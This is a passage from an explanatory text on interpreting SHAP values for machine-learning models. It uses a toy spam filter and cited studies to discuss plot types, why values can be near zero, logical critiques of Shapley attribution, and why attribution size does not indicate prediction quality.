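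The rare, large effects in the mortality model always raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die unusually early when measurements are out of range, but few ways to live unusually long. The choice of features may be part of the reason. Health surveys mostly measure what doctors use to detect disease, so an extreme result usually means illness.

By default, the plot shows only ten of the 79 features, so it can omit a test that matters greatly to very few people, and the reader won't see that test's tail.

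### The case against the plot

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend replacing the beeswarm plot with curves that plot a feature's effect against its value. They connect SHAP with generalised additive models, a family that includes the spam filter. When the features of such a model are independent, a single curve, called a shape function, gives a feature's SHAP value at each of its values.

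The beeswarm plot shows that curve's height as the dot's horizontal position and the feature's value as colour, which people judge much less precisely than position. Enouen and Liu point out that this loses the most information when the curve is cyclic or rises and falls many times.

A good test case from another part of their paper is the function cos(2π*x*₁) + sin(2π*x*₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The two curves look different on a graph, but their rows in a beeswarm plot would have the same outline, because a sine and a cosine take each value equally often over full cycles. Nearly every position in a row would hold dots from four different parts of the feature's range, so the colours would be mixed along the whole row.

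They also object to the colours. When SHAP draws a single prediction as a row of bars, red bars push the output up and blue bars push it down. In the beeswarm plot, red means a high feature value, and a dot's position left or right of zero shows the direction of the push. If the spam filter used *known* instead of *unknown*, the red dots in that row would be at −1, and a reader used to the bars could take them for signs of spam. A scale between two contrasting colours also suggests a meaningful midpoint. SHAP values have one at zero, but a feature such as age does not.

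The complaint about colour is right and easy to address, because SHAP's plotting function accepts other colour scales. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses one from purple to yellow. But Enouen and Liu also suggest that anyone unwilling to inspect all the curves might do better to remove the colour entirely, or to report only the variance of each feature's SHAP values. Without colour, the *unknown* row would be two identical stacks at −1 and +1, and readers couldn't tell whether strangers score higher or lower. The variance would also hide the direction, along with the difference between a common small effect and a rare large one.

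Flattening the curves loses detail, but it puts many features on one page with a common axis. The mortality model would otherwise need 79 separate graphs. Lundberg and colleagues value the plot because it shows the size, prevalence and direction of effects together.

Single curves are also incomplete when features interact, as Enouen and Liu's experiments show. On hourly bicycle rentals, an additive model with one curve per feature left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. Adding joint terms for small groups of features, such as the hour together with whether it was a working day, reduced the additive model's figure to 6.2%. On forest cover data, accuracy was 72.4% for the additive model, 80.4% for the neural network and 82.2% for the model with joint terms.

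Enouen and Liu turn this into a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data and compare its accuracy with that of the model being explained. If the additive model is as accurate, the SHAP values can generally be trusted. If it is much less accurate, interactions are probably important, and neither a row of dots nor a single curve will fully describe a feature's effect.

### Scatter and violin plots

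The scatter plot in the SHAP package is the closest equivalent to those curves that works for any kind of model. It plots one feature's values on the horizontal axis and their SHAP values on the vertical axis. For length in the spam filter, the dots form the curve 3*z*² − 1, which is lowest at medium length and equally high at both ends.

In the filter with the sender-dependent link, each value of *link* has two groups of dots above it, at +0.25 and −0.25. According to SHAP's documentation, this vertical spread represents interactions. The tool can also colour the dots by whichever other feature seems to interact most strongly with *link*, which here would be *unknown*. The plot would then show that a link raises the SHAP value from −0.25 to +0.25 for messages from strangers and lowers it by the same amount for those from known senders, which the beeswarm row doesn't show. The user can cut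 off the horizontal axis at a percentile to exclude outliers, and missing values appear as grey ticks along the vertical axis.

Lundberg and colleagues used such plots to examine their mortality model. Among the many people in the survey with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value of that reading varied, and it raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A beeswarm plot would show these people as red dots scattered along the row, but it wouldn't show that age explained the scatter.

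Each SHAP value can also be split into the feature's own effect and the parts it shares with each other feature. The part shared by age and sex showed that the difference in risk between men and women was greatest at about 60. The beeswarm plot could not show this because men have the higher risk at every age, so their dots for sex are always on the right.

Vertical spread is a sign of interaction only for interventional SHAP, because in conditional SHAP it can also come from features that depend on each other. In the *new domain* example, a stranger's message gets +0.7 for *unknown* if the domain is new and +1.3 if it isn't, although the filter ignores the domain and has no interactions.

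A violin plot keeps the rows of the beeswarm plot but replaces the dots with a smooth outline, drawing only the outliers as points. This is easier to look at when there are thousands of cases. But SHAP's version colours each position by the average feature value there, which would be misleading for message length in the spam filter. Short and long messages are equally common at each SHAP value, so their lengths average out to medium and the whole row would be purple.

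SHAP's layered violin plot avoids that by stacking separate shapes for different ranges of the feature, such as its lowest 5%. Red is always at the outer edge only because the software draws the high values last. The beeswarm plot does no smoothing or averaging, which is a good reason to prefer it as a first view. A scatter plot is then useful for any row whose colours are mixed.

### Direction and cause

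A red stack on the right means that the model gives higher outputs to cases with high values of the feature, not that raising the value would change the outcome in the world. Enouen and Liu distinguish between causing the model to change its prediction and causing the outcome itself, and an interventional SHAP value measures the effect on the prediction. In the census example, the age row shows how the model scores people of different ages in one survey, not how one person's income changes over a lifetime. The 60-year-olds in the data grew up in different conditions from the 25-year-olds.

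A feature can even affect the model's prediction and the real outcome in opposite directions. If a hospital treats patients with a dangerous condition more intensively, and more of them survive as a result, a model trained on its records may learn that the condition lowers the risk of death. The condition's red dots would then be on the left. The plot would describe the model accurately, but a doctor who withheld treatment because of it would harm patients.

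With conditional SHAP, the direction may not describe how the model uses the feature. The row for *new domain* would have red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, showing a clear upward direction even though the filter never uses that feature. Even a row that describes the filter correctly, such as the interventional one for *unknown*, doesn't show what causes a message to be spam. Adding a spammer to the address book lowers the filter's log-odds for their next message by 2 but doesn't change whether that message is spam.

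## Why a SHAP value can be near zero

Almost every dot in the spam filter's *executable* row lies at −0.03, near zero, although a program attachment adds more to the score than an unknown sender does. In the length row, a message with *z* = 0.58 has a SHAP value of 0, although a longer message would score higher. So a feature can have a near-zero SHAP value even if the model uses it heavily. A near-zero value means that the feature's marginal contributions average about 0 for a particular background and output scale. This can happen in several ways, which look the same in the plots.

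| Why the value is near zero | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the feature or hardly uses it | *new domain*, which the filter receives but never uses | Change the feature in many cases. The output barely moves in any of them. |
| The feature's value has about the average effect | *z* = 0.58, or no program attached | Change the feature in this case. The output moves, but the separate marginal contributions are all near 0. |
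| Contributions to different coalitions cancel | both coins in the row (1,1) | Compute the marginal contributions separately. Some are positive and others negative. |
| The background or the output scale hides the effect | *unknown*, against a background of strangers | Recompute with another background, or in log-odds. |

Changing a feature in one case takes only one model run per new value, so it is the easiest test to do first. Changing *new domain* doesn't change the filter's output. Adding a link moves the log-odds by 0.2, so the SHAP values of ±0.1 are small because the effect is small. Attaching a program moves the log-odds by 3, so the SHAP value of −0.03 is small only because messages without a program are so common.

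If the output doesn't change, the next step is to repeat the test on other cases, since a feature may matter only in combination with others. For a tree-based model, a more direct test is to look for a split on the feature. If no tree has one, the model doesn't use the feature.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". The strictest one that concerns the model alone is that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. A weaker one is that the output stays the same for small changes around one case, and a still weaker one is that the slope of the output is 0 at exactly that case. Only the strictest of these guarantees an interventional SHAP value of 0. The length term in the spam filter, 3*z*² − 1, has a slope of 0 at medium length (*z* = 0), where its SHAP value is −1, the lowest it can be.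 At *z* ≈ 0.58, the SHAP value is 0 but the slope is about 3.5.

A curve of average outputs can hide a feature's effect on individual cases. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Its average output is 0.5 whether the first coin lands heads or tails, so the curve for that coin is flat, yet turning the coin over always changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues use the same function to show that a feature can carry no information on its own and still matter once another feature is known.

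A SHAP value can be near zero because of the background data or the output scale, and checking for either effect requires a second calculation. The feature *Unknown* got 0 when the background was only strangers' mail but +1 when it was all mail, and a value that is small on the probability scale can be large in log-odds. If the values come from a sampling method, a small one may also be noise.

### Contributions that cancel

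In the two-coin classifier, the row (1,1) has a log-odds of 1 and a SHAP value of 0 for each coin. Turning over either coin lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.50, which changes the label at a threshold of 0.6. Both coins therefore matter to this prediction even though their SHAP values are 0.

Each coin's SHAP value is zero because its two effects cancel. In the calculation by hand, a coin lowers the expected log-odds by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so the average is zero. These zeros correctly divide the gap between the output and the base value, because the gap is zero and the two coins are interchangeable.

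A feature's SHAP value can be 0 even when its marginal contributions are not, because the value is their average and positive and negative contributions can offset each other. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which says that a feature has a value of 0 if all its marginal contributions are 0, but doesn't say the reverse. Raskutti and colleagues make the point for causal Shapley values, whose value function is the model's expected output if someone set the known features to their values. Adding a feature to a coalition can raise or lower that expected output, and the same holds for the value functions of ordinary SHAP.

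They caution that, to their knowledge, the work they cite on causal Shapley values has not shown that cancellation is common in applications or given a general condition that rules it out. The two-coin example proves that cancellation can happen, but it is not evidence of how often cancellation explains a zero in a credit or medical model.

Cancellation can also occur in methods that don't use Shapley's formula. Integrated gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs, adds up a feature's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the case. Raskutti and colleagues note that positive and negative slopes can cancel along the path. On a path from the shortest message to the longest, the spam filter's length term falls by 3 and then rises by 3, so length would get an attribution of 0.

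SHAP values record only part of what a model does. With four features, the Shapley formula condenses 15 coalition values, not counting the base value, into four numbers, so many different sets of coalition values give the same SHAP values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces this to the linearity axiom and proves a consequence for games with three or more players. Suppose players join one at a time, and we want the order that makes the game's value rise fastest, measured by the area under the curve of that value. The orders fall into at least two groups, and we can alter any game, without changing any Shapley value, so that its best orders all lie in a chosen group.

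If the log-odds in the coin example are instead 21 for (0,0), −9 for each mixed row and 1 for (1,1), the base value is still 1 and both coins in the row (1,1) still have SHAP values of 0. But flipping either coin in that row now lowers the log-odds from 1 to −9.

A model with many features has too many marginal contributions to list, but two of them are easy to compute. One is the feature's contribution when it comes first, which is the expected output with only that feature known, minus the base value. The other is its contribution when it comes last, which is the output minus the expected output with only that feature unknown. With 100 background cases, computing both takes about 200 model runs once the base value is known. For coin 1 the results are −0.5 and +0.5, which shows the cancellation. For length at *z* = 0.58 both are 0.

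For tree models, one can instead split the SHAP value into the feature's own effect and the parts it shares with other features, as Lundberg and colleagues did for age and sex in their mortality model. In the row (1,1), coin 1 has an own effect of −0.5 and a shared part of +0.5, which cancel. Neither check is complete, because contributions can be 0 at both ends of the order and cancel in the middle, as in one of the examples below.

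### Where a feature crosses zero

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value crosses zero where its term equals the background average. For message length, this means 3*z*² = 1, so |*z*| = 0.58. The filter's score rises smoothly through that length, and whether a message there is spam depends mostly on the sender and the attachment.

The length at which the SHAP value crosses zero depends on the background. Suppose the background holds only messages with |*z*| up to 0.5, perhaps because a mail server had already removed the longest and shortest. The average of 3*z*² − 1 is then −0.75, so the SHAP value becomes 3*z*² − 0.25, which is 0 at |*z*| = 0.29. The SHAP value for the length of a message with *z* = 0.4 is −0.52 against all mail and +0.23 against the narrower background, although the filter gives the message the same score in both cases.

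In a model with interactions, the point where a feature's SHAP value crosses 0 can depend on the other features, so there may be no single crossing. On the probability scale, this happens even without interactions in the log-odds, as Kumar and Chandran found for two normally distributed features.

Medical researchers sometimes treat the feature value at which the SHAP value crosses zero as a clinical threshold. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Predictive Model For Heart Failure*, used data from a blood-pressure treatment trial with 9,361 participants, of whom 162 (1.8%) developed heart failure over a median of 3.88 years. They combined those 162 people with 162 randomly chosen others and trained on 60% of this balanced sample. The best model, a gradient boosting machine, reached an AUC of 0.763 on the remaining 40%. For each of its nine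 most important features, they plotted SHAP values against the feature and took the point where the SHAP value was 0 as the feature's threshold.

| Feature | Range with SHAP values above 0 |
|---|---|
| age | 80 years or more |
| creatinine | 1.3 mg/dL or more |
| blood glucose | 108 mg/dL or more |
| triglycerides | 107 mg/dL or more |
| diastolic blood pressure | below 88 mmHg |
| body mass index | below 24.01, or 33.25 and above |

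SHAP values depend on the background sample used for comparison. In the balanced sample, half the people went on to develop heart failure, and their mean age was 74.4, against 67.9 for the rest. If the log-odds changed linearly with age, the SHAP value for age would cross zero at the background's mean age, which is about 71 in the balanced sample and about 68 with the trial's actual mix of people. The fitted model is not linear in age and its crossing is at 80, but that crossing also depends on the background. The base value changes with the background too. The balanced model's base value corresponds to a predicted risk of around 50%, while the actual risk in the trial was 1.8%.

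The point where a feature's SHAP value crosses zero may barely separate people who develop a condition from those who don't. For diastolic pressure that point is 88, which would be nearly useless as a cut-off for deciding whom to worry about. People without heart failure had a mean reading of 79.5 with a standard deviation of 11.8. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of these people fall below 88, on the side with the higher predicted risk, as do about 87% of those who developed heart failure. This is consistent with how SHAP works, because a feature's values average about 0 over the background, so a slightly raised risk for most people can balance a much lower risk for the few with high readings.

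The precision of a figure such as 24.01 is also doubtful. A tree model's output changes in steps, so the crossing tends to fall wherever the trees happened to split, and these trees were trained on only about 194 people. The trial had about 9,200 participants without heart failure, so repeating the draw of 162 and retraining each time would show how much the crossings vary.

A SHAP value above 0 means that the feature pushes the prediction up from the base value. Han and colleagues also state that it indicates a prediction of heart failure, but an 82-year-old whose age raises the prediction can still get a low predicted risk if their other readings are favourable. The points where a feature's SHAP value crosses zero help describe the model, because they show where the feature changes from lowering the output to raising it relative to a stated group. A threshold for treatment has to be based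 on outcomes and on the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

### Features that a decision needs

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a paper by researchers who explain classifiers with logic, argued that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that a prediction depends on and nonzero for one that it doesn't depend on. If so, more accurate computation can't fix the problem, because it comes from the definition.

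*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses sufficient sets of features to define exactly when a prediction depends on a feature. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their values in this case guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

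Relevance can also be defined using contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a set of features, none of them superfluous, that can change the predicted class if they vary while the rest stay fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva show that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so the two definitions are equivalent. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

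In the spam filter, a feature can be relevant in this sense and still have a SHAP value near zero. One example is the long message from a stranger, with no link and no program, at a threshold of 0.9. No message without a program can reach that threshold, so the absence of a program guarantees the label "not spam". Fixing the other three features does not guarantee it, because a program would raise the probability to 0.98. *Executable* is therefore the only relevant feature for this label, yet it has the smallest SHAP value of the four on the log-odds scale, −0.03. Length and sender are irrelevant but have values of +2 and +1.

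That disagreement arises partly because the SHAP values explain the log-odds, while the question is about the label. On the label scale, *executable* had the largest SHAP value for the same message. This difference in scale can't account for Huang and Marques-Silva's own examples, because the SHAP values in them explain the class itself, coded as 0 or 1.

One of these examples has three features, *a*, *b* and *s*, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs *a* when *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1. All eight combinations are equally likely. The case to explain has all three features equal to 1, so the output is 1.

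Two sets are sufficient with nothing to spare. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 1 wherever the switch is. If *b* is 1 and the switch points to it, the output is 1 whatever *a* is. Every feature is in one of these sets, so all three are relevant. The SHAP value of the switch follows from the four coalitions it can join:

| Already known | Expected output before | Expected output after learning *s* | Contribution | Weight |
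|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *a* | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| *b* | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum for the switch is 0. The same calculation gives 0.125 for *a* and 0.375 for *b*. Quick checks miss the switch's effect here because it contributes 0 both when it comes first and when it comes last. Changing the switch alone also leaves the output at 1, because *a* is 1 too. If *b* stays at 1, the output drops to 0 only when both *s* and *a* change.

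The construction works for any odd number of features, three or more. It combines any classifier whose output varies, a copy that reads a separate set of features, and a switch feature that chooses between the two. When both copies receive the same values and output 1, the switch's SHAP value is 0, because whenever the switch raises the expected output for one coalition, it lowers the expected output by the same amount for the mirror-image coalition, in which the copies trade places. Huang and Marques-Silva use another construction to produce cases in which a relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0 and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. In a third construction, the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value.

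The simplest version appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1. Fixing *x*₁ at 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of *x*₂, so *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only *x*₁ known, 1.25 with only *x*₂ known and 1 with both known. The feature *x*₁ contributes +0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The feature *x*₂ contributes +0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

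### Replies to the logical argument

One answer is that SHAP values and logical relevance measure different things. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average output. Learning that *x*₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 when *x*₁ is unknown. Logical relevance depends on which feature values guarantee the output, and ignores how likely a combination of values is or how much it changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues similarly treat different notions of relevance as answers to different scientific questions, with no single correct notion.

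Huang and Marques-Silva reply that, according to early work on Shapley explanations, a feature with no influence on the prediction would get 0. In their example, *x*₂ has no influence on the prediction once *x*₁ is 1, yet it gets 0.25. But the axiom behind the early claim applies only to features that never make a marginal contribution, and *x*₂ makes one whenever *x*₁ is unknown. The axiom holds, but the plain-language version is a stronger claim than the axiom supports.

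The examples refute a common reading of SHAP, in which a value of 0 means that the decision didn't need the feature. They don't refute SHAP as a way of dividing up an output. Kumar and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2020 without using formal logic. They found that the game Shapley's formula solves does not match the uses people propose for its solution, and they advised against those uses except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

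Another objection is that the earlier examples are artificial. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), a follow-up to the refutation, notes that they might come from a small number of suitable cases and that they treat classes as numbers, whereas many classifiers output probabilities. Later examples avoid the second problem. In one, from Létoffé and colleagues, the model has two continuous features and a continuous output whose slope is bounded, so small changes in the input can't cause sudden jumps in the output. The relevant feature again gets a SHAP value of 0, and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

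Huang and Marques-Silva leave the question of how often this happens to further research. Earlier work had found such functions by searching every function of up to four yes-or-no features, and they acknowledge that this didn't settle whether the problem was confined to very small functions or to a negligible number of them. For larger numbers of features, they prove a lower bound on the number of functions with the problem, which they describe as fairly loose. With five features, at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions give a relevant feature a value of 0. Even a full count would weight every possible function equally, but training doesn't produce every function with equal probability.

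The 2026 paper does include trained models, comparing SHAP's ranking of features with the ranking from nuSHAP, a tool built on the logical definition, for five types of classifier and 11 data sets. The average overlap between the top of the two rankings, where 0 means none and 1 means identical, ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower data. Létoffé and colleagues summarise this as essentially no correlation, which overstates it, since the overlap was 0.5 or more on several of the simpler data sets. The comparison confirms that the two definitions often rank features differently in trained models, but it can't show which tool is at fault.

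The third response keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva themselves argue for this in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), tracing the misleading values to the value function rather than to the Shapley value. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé likewise argue in *The Explanation Game* (2025) for keeping Shapley values under a new definition of SHAP scores. The value function in nuSHAP assigns a coalition 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

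Under this rule, adding a feature to a coalition can never lower its worth, because a guarantee still holds when one more feature is fixed. Marginal contributions are therefore never negative and can't cancel out, so a value of 0 now does mean that the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. In the switch example, *b* gets 2/3, while *a* and *s* get 1/6 each. Each coin in the row (1,1) gets 1/2. For the long message from a stranger, explained by its label, *executable* gets the full value of 1.

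The new values leave out most of what a SHAP plot displays. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they have no direction or unit, and a beeswarm plot of them would have nothing to the left of zero. They are also hard to compute. Nobody has found an exact algorithm that stays fast as the number of features grows, so nuSHAP estimates the values by sampling. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of cases, so a guarantee may hold on the sample but fail on an unseen case.

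For a numerical output, the user must also choose how large a change counts. If the spam filter's log-odds must stay exactly the same, all four features have to be fixed, so each gets 1/4 for every message. If changes of up to 0.5 don't count, the link gets 0 and the other three features get 1/3 each.

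## Near-zero values and the quality of a prediction

SHAP values do not show whether a prediction is correct, and their size alone does not show how confident the classifier was. So if every SHAP value for a case is near zero, that does not mean the classifier found no evidence and was only guessing, or that its prediction is poor.

### No true label in the formula

The SHAP calculation uses only the model, the case being explained and the background data. Training labels shaped the model, but the calculation does not use the true label of the case.

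Suppose two people receive the same newsletter at the same length, from a sender in neither address book. Only one of them signed up for it, so it is spam for the other. The spam filter gives both copies the same log-odds and the same SHAP values, so its label is wrong for one of them, and no plot of those values could show which.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether it predicts the true outcome. They turn the explanation into a predictor by adding up the typical attribution for each feature value, then compare its predictions on unseen data with the model's own score and with the true outcome. A faithful explanation of a bad model should do well on the first test and badly on the second.

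### When every value is near zero

If all the SHAP values are near zero and there are only a few of them, the output is close to the base value. The confidence of the prediction then depends on where the base value lies:

| Base value (log-odds) | Probability of "yes" | Label at a threshold of 0.5 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.89 | 0.02 | no | 0.98 |
| −2.0 | 0.12 | no | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |

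A model that screens for a rare disease might have a base value of −3.89 in log-odds. If a person's SHAP values are all near zero, the model confidently predicts that they don't have the disease, and if the model is calibrated, about two in a hundred such predictions are wrong. In a model with a base value of 0, the same SHAP values would give a predicted probability of about 50%.

Larger SHAP values can make a prediction less confident. The spam filter's base value is −2.0, so a message whose SHAP values add up to 0 is classified as "not spam" with confidence 0.88. A fairly long message (*z* = 0.84) from a stranger, with no link and no program, gets +1 for the sender, +1.13 for length, −0.1 for having no link and −0.03 for having no program. These values add up to +2.0, which brings the log-odds to 0 and the probability of spam to 0.50. They would have to add up to +4 for the filter to predict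 "spam" with confidence 0.88.

An output near the base value can also come from large values that cancel. A medium-length message from a stranger, with no link or program, gets +1 for the sender and −1 for length. The two small values bring the total to −0.13, which gives a spam probability of 0.11, close to the 0.12 at the base value. No message on this filter has near-zero values for every feature, because *unknown* always contributes +1 or −1.

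A prediction can be wrong even when its large SHAP values all point the same way. Suppose a new colleague who is not yet in the address book sends a very long message with a link. The SHAP values are +1 for the sender, +2 for length, +0.1 for the link and −0.03 for the missing program. Added to the base value of −2, they give a log-odds of 1.07 and a probability of 0.74, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter labels a legitimate message as spam.

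### Classifiers that grade quality

When a classifier judges quality, for instance by grading essays as good or poor, a SHAP value of zero means that the feature did not move the output away from the average. This is especially easy to mistake for a bad mark, but the average may be a good grade or a bad one. If an essay has near-zero values throughout, its predicted probability of being poor is about 20% when the base value for "poor" is a log-odds of −1.39, and about 80% when the base value is +1.39.

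Values on only one side of zero push towards "poor", and which side depends on the output that the plot explains. For log-odds, Lin and Fukuyama give the usual rule that positive values push towards success and negative values towards failure. "Success" here means the class coded as 1, even if that class is undesirable.

*FakeSpotter* (2026) classifies texts as misinformation or true. Its SHAP values are in log-odds of misinformation, so positive values are unfavourable. In its plot for short texts, a high score on one feature sometimes added more than 2.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of misinformation by more than 12. A high score for referential support lowered the log-odds the most. Because the model is a logistic regression, a near-zero value for referential support means that the text has about the average amount. A text with no referential support would get a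 positive value, which raises the predicted odds of misinformation.

If a classifier grades essays as "poor", "fair" or "good", a feature of an essay might have SHAP values of 0 for "poor", +0.10 for "fair" and −0.10 for "good", in probability. The feature shifts predicted probability from "good" to "fair" and leaves "poor" unchanged, which a plot for "good" alone wouldn't show.

### Attribution size in right and wrong predictions

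If small SHAP values indicated poor predictions, a classifier's mistakes should have smaller values than its correct answers. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared the two for two neural networks that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. Both were trained on BABE, a collection of sentences labelled by experts. One is called bias-detector, and the other had extra training on news text before it was trained on BABE.

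The SHAP values are in units of the probability of "biased". Ghosh summed the values of the word fragments in each word and averaged the absolute values in each sentence. For each network, the sample consisted of 100 true positives (biased sentences labelled as biased), 100 true negatives and every false positive (unbiased sentences labelled as biased).

| | bias-detector | Network with extra news training |
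|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out sentences | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| False positives | 37 | 12 |
| Average size of SHAP values in false positives | 0.0354 | 0.0215 |
| Average probability of "biased" in false positives | 0.796 | 0.673 |
| SHAP values in false positives compared with true positives | larger | smaller |

The two networks show opposite patterns on the same data, so the size of the SHAP values is not a general guide to whether a prediction is correct. The evidence for either pattern is weak, because twelve false positives is a very small sample and the only significance test compares the networks' errors, not their SHAP values. The averages also depend on sentence length, since a total SHAP value of 0.4 averages 0.04 over ten words and 0.02 over twenty. The figures do fit the arithmetic of SHAP, since Bias-detector was more confident in its mistakes and a more extreme probability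 usually requires larger values.

Ghosh found it puzzling that some of the top words in bias-detector's false positives, such as "said" and "could", had negative values although the network confidently predicted bias. The values in each sentence have to add up to the predicted probability minus the base value, so other words must have outweighed the negative ones, or the base value was already high. The suggested reason for the negative values is that values for single words miss interactions, but SHAP divides interactions among the words.

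Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined a neural network that missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments in its test set. The missed comments were often indirect or rhetorical, and their attributions were weak and spread over many words. False alarms tended to depend on a single trigger word. These findings rest on a few selected examples, and the paper's summary combines SHAP with integrated gradients.

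Weak values would be a useful warning only if they were rare among the comments that the network correctly labeled "not toxic". The comparison leaves out those 3,566 comments. When most comments are harmless, a network can predict "not toxic" without strong evidence, and it will do so for ordinary comments as well as subtle insults.

### Rankings that change from run to run

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* used four data sets about credit, income and diabetes to measure how much the rankings from KernelSHAP and a similar sampling method change between runs for the same prediction. The researchers ran the calculation five times for each test case, with a new background of 100 cases each time, and compared the rankings.

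A neural network gave one credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs. The SHAP value for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This applicant's SHAP values were unusually unstable; in the typical case from the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

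On a data set of 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on their payments, the top feature for the same type of network differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs, compared with 4% to 6% on the two small data sets. The researchers also compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but on the borrower data the rankings for confident predictions were sometimes less stable.

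Near-zero values are a likely reason the feature ranking changes between runs. Most borrowers get a confident "no" without large contributions from any feature, so the features are nearly tied and a little sampling noise reorders them. The values themselves changed little on this data. In such a case, it is more accurate to report that every value is tiny than to list the top three features, which may be different on the next run.

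Using more background cases makes the explanations more stable. For the network on the borrower data, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. Replacing the random background with typical cases found by k-means clustering made the runs agree closely but could move them all away from the full-data answer, so repeating a calculation can reveal noise but not an error that every run shares. For a decision tree on the same data, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three from the calculation with the full training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

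### Intervals around SHAP values

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, looked at how much SHAP values depend on a few training cases. A leaf of a decision tree predicts the share of its training cases that belong to the class of interest. Zhu and colleagues keep the tree's splits fixed and add a small number of imaginary cases with unknown labels. If a leaf has *n* cases of the class among *N* in total, *m* extra cases could move its prediction anywhere in the range

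$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

A leaf with one positive case out of five predicts 0.20. Adding two cases could move that prediction as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.43, depending on their class. For a leaf with 40 positive cases out of 200, the range is only 0.20 to 0.21. To get an interval for a feature's SHAP value, the method places the extra cases where they would lower the value most, then where they would raise it most.

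For random forests with 100 trees, the intervals were wider where the forest was less certain. The researchers measured certainty as the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, and the rank correlation between this gap and interval width was −0.74 on diabetes data, −0.72 on mortality data, −0.65 on radar data and −0.46 on breast cancer data. When they retrained the forests 100 times on resampled data, the features whose values varied most across the retrained forests tended to have the widest intervals, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92. For single trees, these correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57.

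The width of a leaf's range is *m*/(*N* + *m*), which depends on the leaf's size and not on its mix of classes. Width is probably linked to certainty because trees stop splitting a group once it contains a single class. Cases predicted with high certainty then often end up in large leaves, while ambiguous ones end up in small leaves after many splits. But certainty here means the forest's own probability. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether wide intervals go with wrong predictions, and a forest can give a wrong prediction a high probability and narrow intervals.

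A near-zero SHAP value can have a very narrow interval. For one patient whom a decision tree classified as diabetic, the SHAP value for blood glucose was +0.357, with an interval from 0.334 to 0.365. The value for the number of pregnancies was −0.003, and its magnitude ranged only from 0.002 to 0.003, so the model's small use of that feature was among the most certain parts of the explanation.

These results are consistent with the unstable rankings for confident predictions. Small values usually move by small amounts, so their intervals are usually narrow. The gaps between neighbouring values can be even smaller, so these small movements can still change the ranking.

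### What does measure quality

Each question about the quality of a prediction has its own measure, and most of them need true labels:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often is the classifier wrong? | Error on held-out labelled cases, counted separately for each kind of mistake |
| Does a probability of 0.74 mean 74%? | Calibration over many held-out cases |
| How likely is this label to be right? | The predicted probability, if the classifier is calibrated |
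| Would a retrained model agree? | The spread of its probability across models trained on resampled data |
| Which features reduce or increase the error? | SHAP values of the loss |

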